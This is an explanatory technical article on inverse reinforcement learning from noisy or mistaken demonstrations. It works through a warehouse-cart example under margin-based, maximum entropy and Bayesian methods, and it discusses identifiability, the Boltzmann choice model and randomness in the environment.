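# Inverse reinforcement learning from unintentionally flawed demonstrations: sensor noise, chance, inattention and fatigue

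## What inverse reinforcement learning does, and how a well-meant demonstration goes wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. Researchers call this person the demonstrator, though it can also be a machine. The goal is to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

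Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer who rewards the car for matching the speed of the traffic also has to account for the gap to the car behind, and then balance the two by trial and error. The survey also describes an early success in which researchers used recordings of an expert helicopter pilot to learn the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight. They then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the learned reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres.

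*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it. Economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s. Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, whose abstract defines it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". This definition assumes that the behavior is recorded correctly and that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Either assumption can fail even when the demonstrator is honestly trying to do the task well.

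### The cart and the two aisles

Take a warehouse worker who steers a cart from a loading bay to a shelf. One aisle is 30 metres long and dry. The other is 20 metres long and has a wet floor. On ten trips the worker takes the long aisle nine times and the short one once, although the long aisle is always better by the worker's own lights: every ten metres cost one point of effort, and a wet floor costs two points for the risk of a spill. That makes −3 for the long aisle and −4 for the short one. (These are made-up numbers, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

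The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the cart's possible positions (at the bay, in either aisle, at the shelf), and its actions are what the worker can choose to do in each state. Transition probabilities, written T(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R scores states or actions. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, though on a trip this short γ can be 1.

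A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At the bay, the worker's observed policy gives the long aisle a probability of 0.9 and the short one 0.1. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking it and acting well from then on. At the bay, Q(long) = −3 and Q(short) = −4.

Many IRL methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. Here the features are metres travelled and wet aisles crossed, with a penalty of d per metre and r per wet aisle. The true values, which the learner is not given, are d = 0.1 and r = 2. A behaviour's feature expectation is the average amount of each feature it accumulates. For this worker, it is 29 metres and 0.1 wet aisles per trip.

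Arora and Doshi define IRL as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded sequences of states and actions (trajectories), given an MDP without its reward function. The definition also requires that the learner has observed every trajectory perfectly.

A robot that learns the worker's preferences, instead of copying the worker's turns, can still choose a route when the layout is new. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes a robot that learns to cross a city from example routes. If it only copies turns, it has nothing to copy at the first intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan its own route. Likewise, if the warehouse manager opens a third aisle, the robot can't use a list of past turns to decide whether to take it, but the weights d and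 r still apply.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the worker had taken the long aisle all ten times. The long aisle is optimal whenever 30d ≤ 20d + r, or r ≥ 10d. The true weights satisfy this condition, but so do weights that make a wet floor a hundred times worse. So does d = r = 0, which makes every action equally good and therefore fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and treated it as a key issue from the start.

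More data from the same warehouse would not resolve the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns for a demonstrator who picks every action with positive probability. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers in the reward function undetermined, even for an observer who knows the policy exactly.

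Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, call the rewards that explain the same behaviour the feasible set. They point out that these rewards may lead to different policies in a new setting, so a learner needs a further criterion for choosing what to do. The ambiguity does less harm in the original setting. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Arora and Doshi recommend judging IRL in general in a similar way, by comparing how much true reward the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy collect and ignoring whether the reward numbers match.

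### What one slip does

With the tenth trip included, a method that requires every demonstrated action to be optimal must satisfy both Q(long) ≥ Q(short), from the nine long trips, and Q(short) ≥ Q(long), from the single short one. Both hold only if the two values are equal, which restricts the weights from the region r ≥ 10d to its edge, r = 10d. Under the learned weights, a wet floor is exactly as bad as ten more metres of walking, but for this worker it is as bad as twenty.

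The nine-to-one ratio doesn't affect this result. 999 long trips and one short one would give the same answer. The learned weights can also make the robot choose the wrong aisle, which is worse than a harmless tie. If the manager rearranges the racks so that the long aisle grows to 35 metres, the worker would still prefer it, because it scores −3.5 and the wet aisle scores −4. A robot with the learned weights would compare 35d for the long aisle with 30d for the wet one, and take the wet aisle every time.

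Comparing whole policies, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does, has the same problem. In the version that Gammelli and colleagues present, the algorithm searches for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy tried so far by the widest possible margin t. Suppose the policies tried so far are "always long" and "always short". The worker's behaviour is a mixture of the two, and no mixture can outscore both, whatever the weights. The best available margin is therefore t = 0, which zero weights achieve. Gammelli and colleagues warn of this trivial solution when the expert is suboptimal. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the result comes close to the demonstrator, slips included. A policy that matched 29 metres and 0.1 wet aisles would go through the puddles on one trip in ten and average −3.1 instead of −3.

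The textbook's remedy is slack. Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, lets the weights violate some of the constraints but penalizes the violation. If the cart's learner applies this idea trip by trip, it requires the chosen aisle to beat the other by 1 point and adds any shortfall to the penalty. If the learner rates the aisles equal, each of the ten trips falls short by 1, for a total penalty of 10. If it rates the long aisle 1 point better, nine trips have no shortfall and the odd one falls short by 2. The second rating has the lower penalty, so the learner again recovers the preference shown in the majority of trips. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar softening of Ng and Russell's method, for cases in which no reward makes the observed policy optimal. The size of the recovered preference is unreliable, though, because it depends on the margin the designer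 chose. A margin of 1 produced a preference of 1, and a margin of 5 would have produced 5.

A newer proposal, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the optimality requirement directly. Kim and colleagues observe that IRL still typically assumes a single optimal demonstrator, which real data do not fit because of limited skill, resource constraints and data corruption. Their method keeps every reward under which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score by at most a stated amount ε. For the cart, let Δ = Q(long) − Q(short). The worker's mixture loses 0.1Δ per trip if Δ is positive and 0.9|Δ| if Δ is negative. With ε = 0.1, the method keeps values of Δ from about −0.11 to 1.

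That range contains the true preference and excludes any strong preference for the wet aisle. It also contains indifference, so Kim and colleagues need additional steps to exclude uninformative rewards. The method also requires someone to supply ε, and the bound is meaningful only if the scale of reward is fixed. Their recovery guarantees assume that the supplied ε does not rule out the rewards they aim to recover. At ε = 0.05, the range for the cart would end at 0.5 and exclude the true preference.

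### Where the slip enters

Slack and suboptimality bounds limit the amount of error but don't specify its cause. How much evidence the tenth trip provides depends on that cause.

Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot with two equations, one for how its state changes under an input and one for how the state appears in a measurement. Before either equation applies, a human demonstrator perceives the situation, chooses an action based on the reward, and carries it out. The world then moves to its next state, and a sensor records a measurement. An accident at any of these steps can produce the same log entry, "short aisle".

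| Link | Source of error | What happened on the tenth trip |
|---|---|---|
| The worker perceives the state | Imprecise senses | Glare made the wet floor look dry |
| The worker picks an action | Lapse of attention | The worker was thinking of something else and turned without choosing |
| The worker carries it out | Imprecise movement | The worker turned the handle too little, and the cart rolled into the wrong aisle |
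| The world responds | Chance | A wheel caught in a floor joint and swung the cart round |
| The sensor records | Sensor noise | The cart went down the long aisle, and the position tag reported the short one |

Fatigue has no row of its own because it affects several links at once. The demonstrator's senses, choices and movements can all get worse as the shift goes on.

For a single step the chain becomes a product of probabilities, summed over everything the learner cannot see:

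P(o | s, R) = Σ P(ŝ | s) · P(a | ŝ, R) · P(u | a) · T(s′ | s, u) · P(o | s′)

Here s is the true state, ŝ the state as the person perceives it, a the intended action, u the executed action, s′ the next state and o the sensor reading. The reward R appears in only one factor. A method that assumes the person's senses, the person's hands and the sensors are exact treats three of the other factors as certain, so it must attribute any discrepancy that arose in them to R.

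The same log entry can thus support quite different conclusions. If the position tag misfired, the worker went the long way ten times out of ten, and the preference may be stronger than it appears from the log. If the worker's mind had wandered, the trip is no evidence about the reward. If glare made the floor look dry, the worker compared −2 with −3 and rightly chose the short aisle, so the trip is good evidence that distance matters to this person. Information about the glare would be a reason to keep that trip, but a learner might discard it if it were flagged only as an error.

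Surveys of the field sort the problem differently. Arora and Doshi treat inaccurate and incomplete perception as one of several extensions of standard IRL, alongside incomplete models and multiple reward functions. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) discuss failed demonstrations under maximum entropy methods, incomplete observations under partial observability, and "problems related to demonstrated data" under open questions. They also note that recordings include unnecessary motions that a learner should not imitate. Attention and fatigue appear in none of their headings. This arrangement suits a reader who is choosing an algorithm, but it is less useful to someone who has a flawed log and suspects a particular cause.

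### Accidents, biases and deceit

All the errors in the table are accidental. A worker who firmly but wrongly believes that the long aisle measures 50 metres shows systematic bias, an error that repeats because its cause is a lasting feature of the person. This worker values the long aisle at −5 and the short, wet aisle at −4, and so takes the wet aisle on every trip. A hundred more trips would look the same, and a learner that assumes the worker's beliefs are correct will infer that a wet floor hardly matters.

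Systematic errors are not necessarily harder to handle than random ones for a learner with the right data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tests a method that learns the link between behaviour and reward from labelled data. The tests used reaching tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. The method worked well with very noisy demonstrations, even with a single one. It did substantially better when the behaviour was badly suboptimal but consistent enough to invert, meaning that each reward still led to its own recognisable behaviour. That makes sense, because noise destroys information about the reward, while a consistent quirk only changes how the behaviour encodes it. But the method needs labels to learn that encoding, and someone with only the warehouse log has none.

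A deceptive demonstrator, by contrast, makes errors deliberately to mislead the learner. A worker who wants the robot to fail could take the wet aisle whenever the recorder is on, and could change tactics once the learner started to discount those trips.

Accidental errors have no purpose, but they do not necessarily cancel out. The worker's best choice is the long aisle, so every wrong turn leads to the worse option. Glare, floor joints and position tags do not react to what the learner infers, so the learner can model the errors separately from the reward. It can estimate their rate from a sensor test or from repeated trips, which a cooperative worker will make on request. It can also assign mistakes a probability, as maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL do.

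Repeated demonstrations help a great deal under these conditions. If the worker ends up in the wet aisle with probability 0.1, independently on each trip, a learner who sees one trip gets the wrong impression 10% of the time. Over ten trips, the chance that the worker ends up in the wet aisle at least half the time is only about 0.16%. Much of this improvement depends on the trips being independent. A worker at the end of a double shift may slip up on several trips in a row for the same reason, and ten such trips provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

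## How maximum entropy and Bayesian methods absorb random mistakes

A learner that gives every action some probability can fit the cart's ten trips without rating the two aisles as equal. It treats the single trip down the wet aisle as unlikely, and the worse that aisle is for the worker, the less likely the trip. Two methods brought this idea into IRL. Bayesian IRL, from 2007, computes a probability for each candidate reward function, and maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), from 2008, finds a single set of reward weights. Researchers still build on both. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MaxEnt IRL to account for variability in expert behaviour.

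### From feature counts to path probabilities

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's behaviour accumulate the same features, on average, as the demonstrator's. For the cart, that means 29 metres and 0.1 wet aisles per trip. Many different behaviours can meet this requirement. If the warehouse had a second dry aisle, also 30 metres long, the learner could match the averages by sending nine trips in ten down either dry aisle, or by splitting those nine between the two in any proportion.

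Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible paths ζ. With 45% on each dry aisle and 10% on the wet one, the entropy is 0.95. Putting the whole 90% on one dry aisle lowers it to 0.33. The method therefore selects the even split, which makes sense because any other split would imply a preference between two aisles with identical features.

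For a deterministic task, in which an action always has the same result, this principle leads to a formula in a few lines. Let f(ζ) be the feature counts of a path and f̃ the demonstrated average. The distribution must satisfy Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃, and its probabilities must add up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint (θ to the features, λ to the total) and looks for the maximum of

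L = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0. The logarithm of a path's probability is therefore θ · f(ζ) plus a constant, or

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. The multipliers θ double as reward weights, since θ · f(ζ) is a weighted sum of the path's features. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general version that also holds when transitions are random, a case that Ziebart and colleagues covered only by an approximation.

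### What the slip does to the estimate

With only the two original aisles, the formula reduces to P(long)/P(short) = exp(reward of long − reward of short). The ratio in the worker's log is 9 to 1, so the estimated reward advantage of the long aisle is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

The ratio affects the estimate here, though it made no difference under a strict optimality requirement. The estimated advantage is 4.60 at 99 to 1 and 6.91 at 999 to 1, so a slip lowers the estimate without erasing it. If a log contains no slips, the fit keeps improving as the advantage grows, and no finite value is best. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing for sampling error in the feature averages amounts to adding such a penalty.

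A robot that plans with the learned reward picks the better aisle every time, while one that samples from the fitted distribution repeats the slip on one trip in ten. The difference grows on longer tasks. On a route with 20 junctions and a 10% chance of a slip at each, a robot that copies the random policy completes only 12% of its trips without an error. Ziebart and colleagues use Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee, which covers only the copied behaviour. Planning can do better than the demonstrator, but only if the learned reward ranks the paths correctly.

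### Fitting the weights

In larger tasks the learner climbs the log-likelihood of the demonstrations step by step. The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the features that the current weights predict:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f(ζ)

If the demonstrator crosses fewer wet floors than the model predicts, the learner lowers the reward it assigns to wet floors. Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) note in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the log-likelihood is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

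In the cart example, this procedure recovers the correct preference between the two aisles but not the correct weights. At zero weights, each aisle has probability 0.5, so the model's average trip covers 25 metres and 0.5 wet aisles. The log averages 29 metres and 0.1 wet aisles per trip. The gradient is therefore +4 for metres and −0.4 for wet aisles, and the learner starts by rewarding distance. It stops when the weights reach about +0.22 per metre and −0.02 per wet aisle. These weights give the correct advantage of 2.20 and match the log exactly, but they imply that the worker likes long walks and barely minds a wet floor. A robot using them would take a 60-metre dry aisle if one were available.

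Only a different layout would help. Suppose that on ten further trips both aisles are dry, and the worker takes the 20-metre aisle nine times. Then 10d = 2.20, and since r − 10d is also 2.20, the learner infers penalties of 0.22 per metre and 4.39 per wet aisle. One wet aisle is then as bad as 20 metres of walking, which is the worker's true trade-off. With these weights the robot also chooses correctly when the long aisle grows to 35 metres. Cao and colleagues prove the general result that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine it up to a constant.

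Predicting the features takes the most computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by making two passes over the states.

1. The backward pass starts with Z = 1 at the possible end states. For each earlier state s and action a leading to s′, it computes Z(s,a) = exp(reward of s) × Z(s′), and then adds up the actions to get Z(s). The probability of an action is Z(s,a)/Z(s).
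2. The forward pass places a probability of 1 on the starting state and moves it along according to those action probabilities. Adding up the probability that arrives at each state over time gives the expected number of visits, and multiplying the visits by the state's features gives the predicted feature counts.

The learner then adjusts the weights and repeats both passes. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published passes only approximate the visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. The exact version they supply recovered rewards better in their experiments.

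### The Bayesian version

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model each decision separately. If the reward function is R, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s,a,R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,a′,R))

where Q\* is the action's Q-value under R, and the sum runs over the available actions a′. This is the Boltzmann choice model. The inverse temperature β expresses how much confidence the learner has in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spell out the extremes in terms of the temperature 1/β: near zero the demonstrator always takes the best action, and at infinity the demonstrator wanders at random.

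Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the reward and follows one policy throughout, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate decisions. They then multiply the result by a prior, the probability of each reward function before any demonstration, and rescale to get the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the demonstrations.

In the cart example, the learner starts with three equally probable hypotheses about the long aisle's advantage (1 point, 0, or −1). With β at 2.20, the probability of a long trip is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, respectively. The likelihood of nine long trips and one short one is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 under the first hypothesis, 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 under indifference, and about one in a billion under a preference for the wet aisle. The posterior probability that the worker prefers the long aisle is therefore 97.5%. Ten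 long trips would have raised it to 99.7%, so the slip lowers the learner's confidence by about two percentage points.

The learner still has to choose a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward. This is because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging its value over all the candidate reward functions gives the same number as evaluating it once under the average reward.

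Real tasks have too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, steps between neighbouring reward functions on a grid. At each step it checks whether the current optimal policy remains optimal under the proposed reward, repairs the policy if necessary, and accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how its posterior value compares with that of the current reward. A later sampler, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), needs less computation per step, scales better than PolicyWalk, and also works in continuous spaces.

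Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random tasks of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of flawed demonstrator. One had learned the task by trial and error but had stopped short of the optimal policy. The other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. Neither demonstrator made the Boltzmann errors that Bayesian IRL assumes, which suggests that the method tolerates some mismatch. The comparison favours Bayesian IRL, though, because Ng and Russell's algorithm was designed for optimal behaviour.

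### Choosing between paths and choosing between actions

The two models give identical probabilities for the cart's single choice, but they differ once a task involves several decisions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 splits from the others at the start, while paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then fork.

MaxEnt IRL gives each path a probability of one third. In the backward pass, ignoring the factor all three paths share, the fork has Z = 2 and path 3 has Z = 1, so two thirds of the probability goes towards the fork. The Boltzmann model compares only the best outcome available after each action. Both first actions lead to equally good outcomes, so path 3 gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. From B back to A, the forks are in different places, so the Boltzmann model would give the same three paths different probabilities.

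Under the action-level model, the best path may not be the most likely one. If path 3 is half a point worse than the others and β is 1, the model still gives it a probability of 38%, against 31% for each of the better paths. MaxEnt IRL gives it 23%, against 38% for each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a defect of the action-level model. They add in a later paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, that fitting the model is a non-convex problem in which a search can get stuck at a local maximum.

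The computational point is a real advantage for MaxEnt IRL, but whether the other point is one depends on how the demonstrator makes choices. A driver who compares whole routes on a map before setting off may well behave as MaxEnt IRL predicts, but an indifferent person who tosses a coin at each junction takes path 3 half the time. If the worker decides junction by junction and the learner assumes the worker chose between whole paths, the 38% in the example would look like a slight preference for the worst of the three.

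### A careful worker or a strong preference

The cart's log determines only the product of β and the advantage. A product of 2.20 could equally come from a careful worker (β = 2.2) with a mild preference of 1 point or a careless worker (β = 1) with a stronger preference of 2.2 points. The weights from the two layouts came out at 0.22 and 4.39 instead of the true 0.1 and 2 because both are multiplied by the worker's β.

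Researchers usually deal with this by fixing β in advance. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) sets the temperature to 1 "without loss of generality". In the standard baseline that Kim and colleagues analyse, the learner assigns each demonstrator a β before fitting the reward, possibly based on a declared level of suboptimality. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) acknowledges that a separate β seems redundant, because a suitable cost function can already produce any distribution over paths, but keeps the parameter because it can make the search easier and the result easier to interpret.

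*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change, even when β is known. The first, potential shaping, assigns a number to every state and adds to each step's reward the (discounted) number of the state it reaches minus that of the state it leaves. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same.

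The unknown scale doesn't affect the choice of route, because doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. It matters when someone combines the learned reward with numbers from another source. Suppose the manager wants to keep the long aisle clear for forklifts and subtracts 1.5 points whenever the robot uses it. The robot then switches to the wet aisle if the worker's preference for the long aisle is worth 1 point, but keeps using the long aisle if that preference is worth 2.2 points. A Bayesian prior on the size of rewards would settle the question, but the robot's route would then depend on which prior someone chose.

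### Reading the reward off the policy

With enough data to know the demonstrator's policy π, a learner can solve the Boltzmann model directly. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) / β + c(s)

where c(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. Adding the same amount to every action in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For the cart with β = 2.20, the formula gives −0.05 for the long aisle and −1.05 for the short one, and c = −2.95 turns these into the true values of −3 and −4. The rewards then follow from the definition of a Q-value:

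R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state s′. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability has such a solution.

Under this reward, the best action in each state is the one that the demonstrator took most often. So the learner recovers the right behaviour for the original task if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the optimal action more often than any other. This holds even if the errors do not follow the Boltzmann formula, and even if they outnumber the correct actions, provided that they are spread over several alternatives. However, the exact sizes of the rewards do depend on the formula, and so does any decision in a new layout that depends on those sizes.

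Recent work uses a version of this solution for the path-level model, which replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy is a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this idea practical. The learner trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, then uses regression to find a reward that fits the classifier's probabilities and satisfies the designer's chosen normalisation. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimates action probabilities first, then rebuilds the reward for each task and picks the candidate policy with the highest estimated value in a target environment.

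For a deterministic task without discounting, *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the sum of these log-probabilities along a path differs from the true reward only by a constant that depends on the starting state. The most probable path is therefore also the best one, and a planner that maximises log-probability removes the slips without learning the original reward. *Beyond Imitation* applies this to language models fine-tuned on demonstrations, where the actions are pieces of text.

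### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt IRL on real, imperfect driving, using GPS traces that covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (turns from one segment to the next). Each route had 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind.

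After matching the GPS points to roads, they had about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each method predicted the route from the start and the destination.

| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
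| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann action model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Ziebart and colleagues report that MaxEnt IRL's lead over every other method is statistically significant, but the lead is small. MaxEnt IRL beat maximum margin planning by 3.5 percentage points, and beat planning with the action model's learned costs by about 1 point. Planning with those costs did better than following the action model's own most likely path, as one would expect if planning removes slips, but by less than half a point. MaxEnt IRL and the action model differed more in the probabilities they gave to test routes, with average log-probabilities of −6.85 and −7.91. If these are natural logarithms, MaxEnt IRL made a typical route almost three times as probable.

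The study supports the claim that probabilistic models predict imperfect drivers better than a margin method does. Arora and Doshi's survey also cites work in which MaxEnt IRL handled an imperfect demonstration better than maximum margin planning. The study is weaker evidence that these models recover what the drivers wanted. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, and the test routes contain slips too, so a method scores well by predicting what drivers do, including their detours. The filter had also removed the trips that looked worst.

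Some of the apparent slips were probably sensible responses to conditions the model left out. In the later paper, Ziebart and colleagues report that the average match rose to 82.6% when they added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the model. A driver who leaves the fastest road because of an accident is making a good decision, but a model without data on accidents has to treat the detour as chance or lower its estimate of how much the driver cares about speed.

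### Raising the error rate

Only a controlled test can show how the estimate changes as mistakes become more common. In the cart example, suppose the worker always chooses the long aisle when paying attention, but picks an aisle by coin toss on some share of trips. Half of those coin-toss trips end up in the wet aisle.

| Trips with a random choice | Trips in the wet aisle | Estimated advantage of the long aisle |
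|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.94 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.20 |

The estimate shrinks but never changes sign, so a planner given these percentages would choose correctly even in the last row, but a learner with ten trips has to estimate them. At a 45% error rate, the chance that at least half of the trips go down the wet aisle is about 50% with ten trips, and it takes around a thousand trips to reduce it to 0.1%.

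Experiments give a similar but less precise picture. A bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Investigating the extent to which inverse reinforcement learning can learn rewards from noisy demonstrations*, compared rewards recovered from clean and noisy demonstrations. IRL tolerated random actions and sparse noise up to a point, but was more vulnerable to what the thesis calls random bias noise. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) raised the probability that an observer misreads a radar's actions. Neither a version of MaxEnt IRL with a neural network as its reward function nor a maximum likelihood method was sensitive to these errors, though the maximum likelihood method did better with fewer than 300 recorded sequences. The radar itself made no mistakes in this test, so the errors resemble those of a faulty position tag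 more than a worker's slips.

### Which mistakes the models absorb

The Boltzmann model handles mistakes without distorting the inferred reward if they are independent of one another and the odds of each fall exponentially with the reward it loses, at the same rate β everywhere. For the worker, with β = 2.20, a wrong turn that loses half a point should occur on 25% of occasions, one that loses one point on 10%, two points on 1.2%, and three points on 0.14%. The same condition applies to whole paths in MaxEnt IRL.

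People can violate either half of this condition while trying their best. A worker who daydreams on one trip in ten, whatever is at stake, will take a turn that loses three points about as often as one that loses one point. The worse turn then appears on far more than 0.14% of trips, so the learner infers that its penalty can't be very large.

Slips are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose a demonstrator takes the cart down the wet aisle on three trips during one distracted spell, and goes the long way on the other nine. The estimated advantage of the long way is then ln(9/3) = 1.10, half the ln 9 = 2.20 it would be if the spell counted as one mistake.

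## Randomness in the environment

A worker who steers correctly on every trip can still end up in the wet aisle by chance. Suppose a joint in the floor catches a wheel on one in ten attempts to enter the long aisle and swings the cart into the short, wet one. If the log records how the worker turned the handle, the accident does little harm, because the log includes the correct choice and the learner can attribute the result to chance. The learner must infer the choice from the result if the log records only the aisle.

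If the worker steers for the short, wet aisle on a share p of trips, the cart goes through it on a share 0.1 + 0.9p. If the cart goes through it on 19 trips in 100, p is 0.1, and the estimated advantage of steering for the long aisle is ln 9 = 2.20. A learner whose model omits the joint treats all 19 trips as the worker's choices and gets ln(81/19) = 1.45.

A learner that knows about the joint can still have an unrepresentative sample. Over ten attempts, the wheel has only a 39% chance of catching exactly once, with a 35% chance of never catching and a 26% chance of catching more than once.

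### How MaxEnt IRL credits the demonstrator with luck

To handle random results, Ziebart and colleagues imagined in 2008 that all the dice land before the demonstrator sets off. An outcome sample o fixes where every action would lead. Once o is fixed the task is deterministic, so a path that fits o has probability exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ, o), and averaging over the outcome samples gives the full distribution. That average is usually too hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every o, which leaves

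P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z × Π T(s′|s,a)

where the product runs over the steps of the path.

The trouble shows up in a single choice with β = 1. A safe action pays 1. A gamble pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 0.4. The approximation gives the three possible paths these weights:

- gamble and win: 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46
- gamble and lose: 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.90
- play safe: e¹ = 2.72

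The gamble gets 6.36 out of 9.08, or 70%. A model that compares expected values gives it e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e¹), or 35%.

The winning path alone has a probability of 60%, although someone who gambled every time would win only 10% of the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state more generally that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce a path through it more often than ε. They describe the error as letting the demonstrator choose the outcome at a "log cost". Here that cost is ln 10 = 2.30, which reduces the prize of 4 to 1.70, still more than the safe payment of 1.

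This happens because Z is assumed to be the same whether the gamble will win or lose. Z is 57.3 if the gamble will win and 3.7 if it will lose, so treating the two as equal gives the winning path far too much weight. Without the assumption, the overall probability of gambling is 34%. That figure looks right, but it assumes a demonstrator who knows the outcome in advance, and who gambles 95% of the time when the gamble will win and 27% of the time when it will lose.

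IRL infers reward from behaviour, so the approximation can make a learner underestimate the prize. Suppose the demonstrator compares expected values and gambles 35% of the time. A learner that uses the approximation can match that rate only with a prize of 1.78, so it infers 1.78 instead of the true 4. If the chance of winning later rises to 0.3, the gamble is worth 1.2 to the demonstrator, more than the safe action. A robot using the learned prize values the gamble at 0.53 and chooses the safe action.

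Large losses barely affect the approximation. Gleave and Toyer adapt an example from Ziebart's thesis in which a shortcut leads half the time to a goal worth 1 and half the time to a state worth −100. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut's expected value is −49.5, but the approximation values it at 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31, and would give the same value if the bad state were worth −1,000. A learner that uses the approximation and sees someone avoid the shortcut therefore has to attribute the choice to something other than the danger.

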